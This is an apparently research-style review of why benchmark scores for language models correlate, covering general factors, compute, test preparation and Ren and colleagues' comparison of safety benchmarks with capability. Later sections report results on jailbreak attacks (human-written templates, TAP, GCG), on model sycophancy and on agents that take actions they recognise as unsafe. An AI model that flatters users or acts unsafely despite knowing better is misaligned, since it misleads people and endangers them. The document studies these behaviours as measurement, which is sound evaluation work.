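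The first component explained less of the variance among later models. It explained 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. For models released after that, it explained 64% on four benchmarks, but this figure is based on four models, and Krakauer treats it as descriptive only. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as some developers trained models to reason at length or to use tools.

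With seven models in each period, the fall from 92% to 77% could easily be chance. The two figures correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.89 and 0.72, and a gap that size between two individual correlations would be less than one standard error. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. When scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark, correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

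Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores of all 19 models and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as trade-offs between abilities. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a higher remainder on one benchmark must be offset by lower ones on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

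The average therefore cannot be used to detect trade-offs, but the pattern of correlations may still be informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). These correlations suggest one cluster for hard reasoning and another for more routine procedures, which together account for a small share of the variance.

### Why the studies disagree

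| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | Three correlated factors, together 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor of 65.6%, plus a smaller one |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | Principal components | First component of 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | One factor of 75% |
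| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | Principal components | First component of about half, borderline second |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component of 90% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. A first principal component captures what the tests have in common. Exploratory factor analysis with several factors usually includes rotation, which matches each factor to a group of tests and so divides the common variance among the groups. The average correlation of 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data implies that the first principal component explains at least 58% of the variance, a larger share than Epoch AI found. The same scores can therefore support both a large general component and three correlated factors.

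When all the correlations between benchmarks are positive, the first principal component must have positive weights on every benchmark, so those weights are not evidence of a general ability beyond the correlations themselves.

The percentages also measure different things. For the Danish tasks, Holm and colleagues report 75% from principal components but 93% from factor analysis (95% in their abstract). In their comparison of leaderboards, the first two factors add up to 100% in three of five cases, so the factor figures appear to be shares of the variance that the tests have in common, whereas the 75% is a share of all the variance. Ilić and Gignac's general factor, reported at 65.6%, may be as strong as the Danish one, because the average correlation of 0.73 that Kearns gives for their data implies a first principal component of at least 75%.

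The choice of tests matters more than these technical differences. A factor can appear only if several tests in the set depend on it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because four of their 27 tasks measured language modelling directly. Later studies mostly left such tasks out. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten benchmarks, none of which tested vision, so no visual factor could appear. Epoch AI included visual tests and found signs of a second dimension.

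### From a general factor to a single ability

A general factor summarises how scores vary across a panel of models. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern, psychometric *g*, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes the pattern. A study can establish the pattern without showing that such a capacity causes it.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that a general factor could arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests then share about 490 skills, and their scores correlate at about 490/700, or 0.70. The first principal component of twelve such tests would explain about 72% of the variance in their scores, even though the skills are unrelated. Arda and colleagues found that benchmarks for language models overlap in this way.

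Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component in language models. In the "deep" case, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Both cases would produce roughly the same benchmark scores.

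If developers improve many separate abilities at once, those abilities will look like one, so the case for several abilities does not depend on finding a large second factor. Better evidence comes from models whose training emphasised some abilities over others. Epoch AI observes that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and that its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. DanskGPT-tiny Chat, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that specialises in Danish, did well on Holm and colleagues' writing tasks but failed on knowledge and comprehension. Instruction tuning also has opposite relationships with reasoning and language modelling, which again suggests that these abilities are separate.

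Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is further evidence for the contingent case, since a single ability would make much of that data unnecessary. This evidence is not conclusive, because specialised training could still improve performance on unrelated tasks. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for correlates with the general component.

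Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which of eight figures completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49% of the picture puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28%, compared with a human average of 81% from an earlier study. On a written version with the same number of options, GPT-5 scored 54% and nine people averaged 43%.

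Ten models are too few to rule out a substantial correlation, since the 95% interval around the observed 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The models may also have misread the pictures rather than reasoned poorly about them. The three tests together correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks, so the general factor sometimes extends to unfamiliar tests.

There is also evidence that the scores share a cause other than steady progress on every test. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, all ten correlations among the five benchmarks stayed positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. The shared cause could be model size rather than an ability.

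A capabilities score that combines several abilities can still be a useful summary, but it represents some of them better than others. Scores on the picture puzzles, for example, were almost unrelated to the general average, even though the puzzles test a capability. A safety benchmark that depended on a similarly specialised skill could therefore measure capability and still have a low correlation with the capabilities score.

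## Why the scores move together: compute, release date, test preparation and shared ancestry

A model trained with a thousand times more computing power than another will probably beat it at both medical questions and word puzzles, even if the two tests don't draw on any of the same abilities. Differences in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, could therefore produce much of the correlation between benchmarks. Release dates, practice on test material and shared ancestry among models could also raise or lower the correlation.

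### Compute and the capabilities score

Ren and colleagues used published compute figures where they could find them. Otherwise they estimated compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Llama-2 7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so training it took about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

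Among base models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.965 between compute and the capabilities score. The compute estimates in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) allow a partial check. For 18 of the 27 base models, those estimates also have a correlation of 0.965 with the published capabilities scores. For the chat versions of the same 18 models, the correlation is 0.94, so instruction tuning changes the order only a little.

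Ruan and colleagues examined the relationship between compute and benchmark scores within model families, which are sets of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, and the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance. They then related each model's position on that component, S, to its compute, C, using the equation S = θ log C + ν, where θ and ν are constants that differ from family to family. Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same amount to S.

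The straight line explained more than 90% of the variance within each family. This is weak evidence for any one family, because most have only a few models and a line fits three unrelated points that well about one time in five. But such a close fit in many families is much harder to attribute to chance.

Model families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, used less compute than Pythia 1B but scored 44% on MMLU, while Pythia scored 24%. Families also differ in which skills they gain. CodeLlama 34B and the original Llama 65B used nearly equal compute, but Llama scored higher on MMLU (64% to 55%), and CodeLlama, which had extra training on code, scored higher on the programming test HumanEval (48% to 23%).

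### Holding compute fixed

A partial correlation estimates how closely two benchmarks would agree among models with equal compute. One way to calculate it is to predict each benchmark's scores from log compute, subtract the predictions, and correlate the remainders. The same result comes directly from three ordinary correlations:

r(AB, C fixed) = (r(AB) − r(AC) × r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²) × (1 − r(BC)²))

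Here A and B are the benchmarks and C is log compute. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.675, the mean for the 2024 chat models, and each correlates at 0.8 with log compute. The numerator is 0.675 − 0.8² = 0.035 and the denominator is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the partial correlation is about 0.10. In this hypothetical case, compute accounts for nearly all of the correlation between the benchmarks.

The result depends heavily on the 0.8 correlation between each benchmark and log compute. If that correlation were 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.36, and at 0.6 it would be 0.49. Errors in the compute estimates usually lower the measured correlations with compute, so the formula removes too little of compute's effect.

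The table shows the formula applied to the same 18 base models and three benchmarks, using rank correlations. The scores and compute estimates come from Ruan and colleagues.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | With compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and HellaSwag | 0.82 | −0.26 |
| MMLU and Winogrande | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| HellaSwag and Winogrande | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Compute explains all of the positive correlation between MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and each of the two common-sense tests, but the common-sense tests still correlate with each other when compute is held fixed. Convergent and discriminant validity require this pattern, which is hard to see in the raw correlations because all three are high.

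With 18 models, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly −0.66 to 0.25 for MMLU and HellaSwag and 0.34 to 0.88 for the two common-sense tests. Three benchmarks also cannot represent all twelve in the capabilities score.

A partial correlation near zero between scores, with compute held fixed, would not rule out a general ability. If more compute produces one general ability that raises every score, holding compute fixed also removes most of the differences in that ability. Partial correlations can therefore identify compute as the source of the agreement, but not whether compute raises scores through one ability or many.

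### Removing size from thousands of models

Kearns removed the effect of model size, measured by parameter count, in a much larger panel of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. He treated 19 of BIG-Bench Hard's puzzle types as separate tests. The average Spearman correlation between tests was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tests that involve looking up attributes in a list of objects, and the lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying.

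For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of parameter count, starting from the score expected from guessing. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. He then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of total variance.

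Three quarters of the average correlation therefore remained, much more than in the hypothetical case above. By the partial correlation formula, the average would fall from 0.64 to 0.48 if each task correlated with size at about 0.55 rather than 0.8.

Parameter count is a poor substitute for compute in a panel like this. Llama-3 8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2 7B, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion and so used almost nine times as much compute. Subtracting the effect of parameter count leaves most of that difference in compute uncorrected. All 19 tasks also came from one benchmark with one multiple-choice format, so a model that handles the format badly could score lower on every task. Both problems would raise the remaining correlation.

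#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns also built a structured capabilities model, which includes size from the start. It extends ordinary factor analysis by using the logarithm of parameter count to help predict each latent factor. Two language models of the same size can still differ in ability.

The model also allows for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score. Before fitting it, Kearns transformed each score B using log((B − c) / (1 − B)), where c is the score expected from guessing, and rescaled the result for each task. With five answer options, c is 0.2, so a score of 60% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.10 and 90% becomes 1.95. A gain from 80% to 90% counts for more than any ten-point gain between 60% and 80%, because gains are harder near the top.

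He fitted four five-factor versions, with and without the transformation and with and without size. Including size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters. On the transformed scores, the Akaike criterion fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). However, the versions without size did better on measures of absolute fit. The root mean square error of approximation (also better when lower) was 0.062 without size and 0.068 with it.

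Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for scale. In his plain factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with everyday understanding, and keeping track of several steps.

His own results don't fully support this conclusion. The version with transformed scores but no information about size had almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size. A proxy for size should also track size more closely than these factors do. Size explained only 47% of the variance in his dominant factor. In the earlier studies he reviews, it explained about half of the variance in Burnell and colleagues'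 comprehension factor and a quarter in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

#### Predicting a task from the others

Kearns compared the structured model's predictions with those of two alternatives. He left out one task at a time and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how they depend on those capabilities, then predicted the highest 20%. One alternative was Ruan and colleagues' method, which uses principal components as the capabilities, and the other used only parameter count.

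| Method | Average squared error on the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Parameter count only | 3.56 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but these results don't establish that it predicts better. The difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task, which involves working out when events could have happened.

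Model size explains only part of the pattern. Both methods that used scores on other tasks had lower error than parameter count on all 19 tasks. Models that do well for their size on some tasks tend to do well for their size on others.

### Release date

Two benchmarks can correlate across a panel of old and new models even if they are unrelated within each generation. Suppose half of the models are old and half are new, and the benchmarks have no correlation in either half. If the newer models average two standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across the whole panel is 0.5. With a gap of three standard deviations it is 0.69, about the same as the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns of this effect but doesn't estimate how much of its median comes from release dates.

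Newer models do better partly because developers train them with more compute. The smallest models in the first three Llama generations have 6.7, 7 and 8 billion parameters, but their training used about 4 × 10²², 8 × 10²² and 72 × 10²² operations. Their MMLU scores were 36%, 44% and 66%. Their HellaSwag scores rose only from 78% to 82%, so newer models do not improve equally on all benchmarks.

Krakauer removed linear time trends from 19 models' scores, which gives a rough measure of the correlation that remains after accounting for release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.88 to 0.71. A straight line may not capture all of the progress between 2019 and 2025, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from release dates. The 26 chat models of 2024 were released much closer together, so release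 date is unlikely to explain most of their first component's 67.5% share.

### Test preparation

Developers train models on different data, and some of it resembles benchmark questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and argue that it can explain why one model family seems better than another. It could raise the correlations between benchmarks if some developers prepare their models for every popular benchmark and others for none, or lower them if each developer prepares for different benchmarks.

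The proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, including tests of common sense, mathematics and medicine. The models were both base and instruction-tuned, and none was larger than 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the researchers trained every model for five passes through the same practice questions at three learning rates. They kept the version of each model that did best on a separate set of questions, then scored it on the real test. This produced 1,464 trained models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

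Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without practice, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. With practice, it was 0.76, so they agreed on about 88%. If the scores follow bell curves, these values correspond to Spearman correlations of about 0.71 and 0.92.

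After practice, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau between the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84. For NQ-Open, in which models answer factual questions without a list of options, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Across all benchmarks, the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

Agreement between benchmarks rose after equal practice, which indicates that uneven preparation mostly hides agreement. If preparation for every benchmark had caused most of the original agreement, equal practice should have reduced it. Uneven preparation may also help explain why benchmark rankings agreed less for the 2024 chat models than for the base models. For example, on one of two question-answering tests, the base version of Qwen2.5 14B ranked 2nd and the instruction-tuned version ranked 24th, but after practice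 they ranked 3rd and 4th.

Practice also teaches a model the answer format, so part of the improvement may come from fewer formatting errors rather than more equal knowledge. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks after problems in training, such as a lack of improvement in more than 20% of the models, and this selection could have contributed too. Practice on at most 50,000 questions from one benchmark is also unlikely to undo broad differences in pretraining data.

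A separate check makes it less likely that the practice itself created the common ranking. The researchers measured how well each model predicted texts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before any practice correlated with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average tau of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 among instruction-tuned models, which is unsurprising because tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

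The common ranking probably reflects something close to compute. The first component after practice rises with pretraining compute, and the panel runs from Pythia 70M to models 200 times larger. The near-perfect agreement may therefore not hold among models with similar compute.

### Shared ancestry

The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation assume that each model is an independent observation, but models from one family share training data and methods, and many public models are modified copies of others. So ten variants of one model provide much less information than ten models from separate developers.

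The 18 base models in the compute calculation come from only five developers, and similarities within model families affect the result. All three Falcon models rank five or six places higher on both common-sense tests than on MMLU, while none of the seven Qwen models ranks higher on either common-sense test than on MMLU. These patterns partly account for the correlation of 0.70 that remains between HellaSwag and Winogrande.

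No published study seems to estimate directly how many independent models such a panel is equivalent to. The nearest evidence comes from Ilić and Gignac, who, as Kearns describes, started with 3,862 models from the leaderboard and used clustering algorithms and their own judgement to remove redundant ones, leaving 591. This suggests heavy duplication, but the 591 are not necessarily independent, and different criteria would have left a different number. Kearns excluded only models with missing results, so his panel of 4,395 probably contains many near-copies. He reports that even the correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant because the sample is large, but this is less certain if the number of independent models is much smaller.

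For the 2024 chat models, the 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.84 for the correlation between a single pair of benchmarks assumes 26 independent models. The interval would be roughly 0.23 to 0.89 if those models were equivalent to only 14 independent ones, and −0.06 to 0.93 in the extreme case where each of the eight series counted as one observation.

Shared ancestry makes correlations less certain but not necessarily larger. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the Qwen models, which removes differences between families. Before practice, the first principal component explained 74% of the variance, slightly more than the 70% for the full panel. Differences in size and generation within one family are therefore enough to produce strong agreement between scores.

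### How much correlation each cause leaves

| Possible cause | Panel | Average agreement | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Kearns: 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Spearman 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Compute | 18 base models, three benchmarks | Spearman 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Release date | Krakauer: 19 models, five benchmarks | Pearson about 0.88 | About 0.71 |
| Test preparation | Zhang and colleagues: 61 models, 24 benchmarks | Kendall 0.52 | 0.76 |
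| Shared ancestry | No adjusted estimate | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the possible causes of agreement between benchmarks, compute has the strongest evidence. It correlates almost perfectly with the capabilities score across model families, and within families the first component rises with compute. It is less certain how much agreement remains after accounting for compute. The average remaining correlation of 0.11 comes from only three correlations, one of which is still 0.70, and the large panel that could settle the question has parameter counts instead of compute.

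The reductions in the table cannot be added together, because adjusting for size, compute or date removes much of the same variation. Newer models are usually trained with more compute, and larger models always are when the amount of training data is the same. Test preparation is the only cause that researchers studied by changing the models themselves instead of adjusting the scores afterwards, and it lowered agreement.

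## The 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks with a capabilities score

If extra training compute raises scores on many capability benchmarks, it may also raise scores on safety tests. Ren and colleagues used open models released up to mid-2024 to measure how many safety benchmarks have scores that rise with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, lists their study among the earlier work closest to its own.

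### Why Ren and colleagues ran the comparison

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a blog post in July 2022. He modelled it on greenwashing, in which a company misleadingly presents itself or its products as good for the environment. Ren and colleagues use the word for passing off a technique as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other properties. They think this happens partly because people tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety work. Companies also want to look responsible, especially under pressure from regulators, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety.

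Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI than speed and security are in ordinary software, where a company would struggle to sell a faster program as a more secure one. A more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes, but a malicious user can do more damage with it. Ren and colleagues want to identify differential safety progress, meaning safety improvements beyond those that come with general capability.

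The comparison was also meant to show where safety researchers should spend their time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rich Sutton's observation that AI methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods designed for a fixed amount. By the same reasoning, some safety problems will shrink as models grow, and safety researchers can leave those to the people who build bigger models. The comparison focuses on benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, and leaves aside diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

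### The method and the results

Ren and colleagues tested the same models on capability and safety benchmarks, calculated a capabilities score for each model, and correlated it with the scores on each safety benchmark. As a further check, they correlated the safety benchmark scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The table gives the results for chat models in percent.

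| Area | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench | Quality of answers in 80 conversations, as judged by a language model | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| | Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 77.2 |
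| | QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| | MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous | Not relying on stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3 | −17.5 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5 | 2.8 |
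| | Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA MC1 | Choosing the true answer over a common misconception | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Adversarial text | ANLI | Reasoning about examples written to fool models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| | AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and other changes | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | The same with stronger attacks | 45.8 | 48.5 |
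| Jailbreaks | Human-written | Resisting prompts that people wrote | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| | TAP | Resisting prompts from an attacking model | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| | GCG | Resisting optimised strings of text | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |
| | WMDP, chemical | The same for chemical weapons | −81.1 | −83.0 |
| | WMDP, cyber | The same for cyberattacks | −86.0 | −85.7 |

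Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the 67.5% mean correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, and with the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The 67.5% figure is too low for this comparison, because a typical capability benchmark from outside the set would correlate with the capabilities score at about 81%.

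By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and ANLI are indistinguishable from ordinary capability benchmarks, and QuALITY correlates even more strongly with capability. Chatbot Arena and AdvGLUE correlate less strongly, at about the same level as MATH (61.5%).

With 26 models, the 95% interval for TruthfulQA is about 62% to 91%. The intervals for all three bias tests, the human-written jailbreaks and GCG include zero. The table is therefore good evidence of a difference between, for example, TruthfulQA and the jailbreak tests, but not of a ranking of the jailbreak tests.

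#### Preference ratings and oversight tests

AI companies often describe a model as aligned when it does what people want. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people, or a language model standing in for them, like a model's answers. Ren and colleagues argue that people prefer answers from smarter models, so these ratings mostly measure competence. The result is clearer for MT-Bench, because Chatbot Arena's correlation with the capabilities score is lower and comes from fewer than 26 models, as the site did not list all 26.

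Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot fully check. Researchers have used GPQA and QuALITY in experiments on it because the questions are hard or slow for people to answer. The high correlations are for a model's own accuracy on those questions. An oversight experiment would instead measure whether a person answers correctly more often with the model's help than without it, which Ren and colleagues did not test. They object that researchers in this area often end up just improving accuracy.

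#### Two versions of the paper

The figures above come from the longer preprint. Ren and colleagues also published a version at NeurIPS that uses 22 chat models and 14 capability benchmarks. One of those 14 is GPQA, which the preprint counts as a safety benchmark.

Many results hardly differ between the preprint and the conference version. In the conference version, the correlation with capabilities is 80% for ETHICS, 83% for TruthfulQA and −73% for sycophancy. The sign changes for the ambiguous part of BBQ, from −37.3% in the preprint to +29% in the conference version. It also changes for the three MACHIAVELLI scores, which cover power-seeking, harm to others and ethical violations, from −46%, −50% and −53% to +46%, +48% and +55%. Because the MACHIAVELLI figures are almost the same size in both versions, one version probably has the scoring direction reversed, but it is unclear from the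 text which. The preprint concludes that models score worse on these measures as capability rises, while the conference version concludes that power-seeking decreases.

The conference version repeats the analysis with three narrower scores, for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. The jailbreak correlations stay between −19% and −42% whichever score is used. TruthfulQA correlates at 86% with knowledge and 61% with mathematics, so performance on it seems to depend more on knowledge than on mathematical ability. However, the mathematics score uses only two benchmarks, and one of them, MATH, correlates weakly with the other capability benchmarks.

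### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

As expected, ETHICS scores rose with capability, with a correlation of 82.2%. More capable chat models were also more sycophantic, repeating the user's view more often. The correlation between capability and sycophancy scores was almost the same among base models (−65.6%), so chat training does not seem to have caused the trend.

One possible reason is that a model must understand a user's views before it can flatter the user. A weak model may avoid sycophancy because it fails to recognize those views.

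Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish moral knowledge, which improves with capability, from moral propensities, which do not. The data moderately support the claim about knowledge. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, correlates with capability at 71.7%, but the correlations for the parts of ETHICS range from 75.0% for utilitarianism to 38.8% for deontology, the ethics of duties and rules. The claim about propensities depends on fewer tests. One of them, MACHIAVELLI, adds little support because the sign of its correlation with capability is in doubt and its scores barely differ between models.

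The paper also describes the propensity correlations as low, which is misleading for sycophancy. The sycophancy score's correlation with the capabilities score is −66.8%, about as far from zero as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. This protects against safetywashing only because the sycophancy score tends to get worse as capabilities improve, so a developer cannot advertise it as safety progress.

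*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in several newer benchmarks, where agents recognised an action as unsafe but took it anyway.

### Bias questions with and without the facts

Each BBQ question has two versions. In the ambiguous version, the passage might mention an older and a younger colleague, followed by a question about which of them is forgetful. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that there is not enough information. A model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype. In the disambiguated version, the passage also states who forgot something, so the model only has to read it.

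The ambiguous version of BBQ correlates with capability at −37.3% and the disambiguated version at 76.8%. The disambiguated version in effect tests reading comprehension, and BBQ's developers included it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported the disambiguated results as a safety measure for its Gemma models. A reader who saw only the name BBQ could mistake better reading comprehension for less bias.

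The disambiguated result is solid, since the correlation is also high among base models (83.6%). The ambiguous result is much less certain. It is +29% in the conference version and +30.8% among base models in the preprint. The preprint also lists the same −37.3% for an unrelated bias test that measures which words occur together, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. All of these values are weak, so the contrast between the two versions of BBQ remains even if the sign is wrong.

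Other bias tests show the same split. Winogender, in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, correlates with capability at 75.6%, whereas CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval have low correlations. Two bias tests that both have low correlations with capability may still measure different things, but Ren and colleagues do not report how the safety tests correlate with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) later made that comparison and found that bias benchmarks often rank models inconsistently.

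### True answers and useful answers

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. In the multiple-choice form, MC1, the model picks the true answer from a list. MC1 scores correlate positively with capability even among base models (69.7%), which might be expected to imitate the misconceptions in their training text more closely as they improve.

In the other form of the test, the model answers in one or two sentences, and Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers. They scored them for truth alone and then for truth multiplied by the share of answers that were informative, and the choice between these scores makes a large difference.

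| TruthfulQA, written answers | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 74.7 | 32.8 |
| Informativeness | −49.1 | 23.1 |
| Truth × informativeness | 49.6 | 72.9 |

"I have no comment" contains no falsehood, so it counts as true. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its truth score is 70%, and because every answer is informative, its combined score is also 70%. A second model declines 60 questions and gets 20 of the other 40 right. Its truth score is 80%, but only 40% of its answers are informative, so its combined score is 32%. A model that often declines can therefore score well on truth alone even if it can answer few questions correctly, which probably weakens the truth score's correlation with capability among chat models. The combined score depends more on answering correctly, and it behaves much more like a capability benchmark.

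Among base models, the more capable ones gave fewer informative answers. Some of their higher truth scores may therefore come from evasive answers rather than better knowledge.

A benchmark's overall correlation with capability can also hide differences between its parts. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot made-up content in other models' output. Its overall correlation is 56.7% in chat models, but the correlation is 89.2% for dialogues, 34.2% for summaries and 18.4% for question answering.

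### Altered text, jailbreaks and hazardous knowledge

#### Adversarial text against its plain version

AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a set of standard language tasks, and alters them with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. AdvGLUE++ uses stronger attacks, which its developers optimised against newer models. Both are meant to measure robustness, the ability to perform well on inputs designed to cause mistakes.

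Ren and colleagues checked this directly by also running the unaltered GLUE tasks. Plain GLUE correlates with capability at 61.7%, AdvGLUE at 65.5% and AdvGLUE++ at 45.8%. The changes in AdvGLUE therefore did not weaken the correlation with capability, which was stronger than plain GLUE's on five of the six tasks. AdvGLUE++ had a lower correlation than GLUE on five of the six tasks. But with 26 models, the overall difference of 16 points could be due to chance, and there was little sign of it among base models.

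This comparison is one of the more informative in the study because the two tests differ only in the feature that supposedly makes one of them a safety test. Few of the other safety benchmarks have such a control.

Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, whose questions people wrote to defeat the best models of around 2019, once measured something separate but no longer does. They found a parallel in image recognition. Performance on ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of photographs that confuse image classifiers, correlates at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, whereas resistance to PGD, an attack that computes a new distortion for each model and image, correlates at −41.8%.

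#### Jailbreaks in base and chat models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training should make it refuse. Ren and colleagues tried three kinds on 410 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark for such attacks. They used 1,405 human-written templates, prompts refined by an attacking language model (TAP), and strings of text optimised by an algorithm (GCG). The score is the share of attacks that fail.

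| Attack | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| None (a direct request) | −65.5 | −18.2 |
| Human-written templates | −79.2 | −31.4 |
| TAP | −78.7 | −42.8 |
| GCG | −61.5 | −28.4 |

Base models are not trained to refuse, so it makes little sense to talk about breaking their defences. Even plain harmful requests give a correlation of −65.5% with the capabilities score, probably because weak base models produce muddled answers, which count as failed attacks, while stronger ones produce usable answers.

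Chat models can also fail to comply because they refuse. How often they refuse depends on how the developer trained them as well as on general ability, which would explain why the correlations are closer to zero. If the two panels were independent, the change would be about 2.6 standard errors for the human-written templates but only about 1.5 for GCG, so the evidence of a change is stronger for the templates.

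These were transfer attacks, which attackers develop on one model and then try on others. Attacks tailored to each model might succeed more often and could change the ranking.

Among chat models, the correlation also varied by type of harm. It was most negative for misinformation requests in all four rows, reaching −56.8% for TAP. Developers may have trained their models to refuse these requests less firmly than requests for help with weapons, or more capable models may write more convincing falsehoods. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

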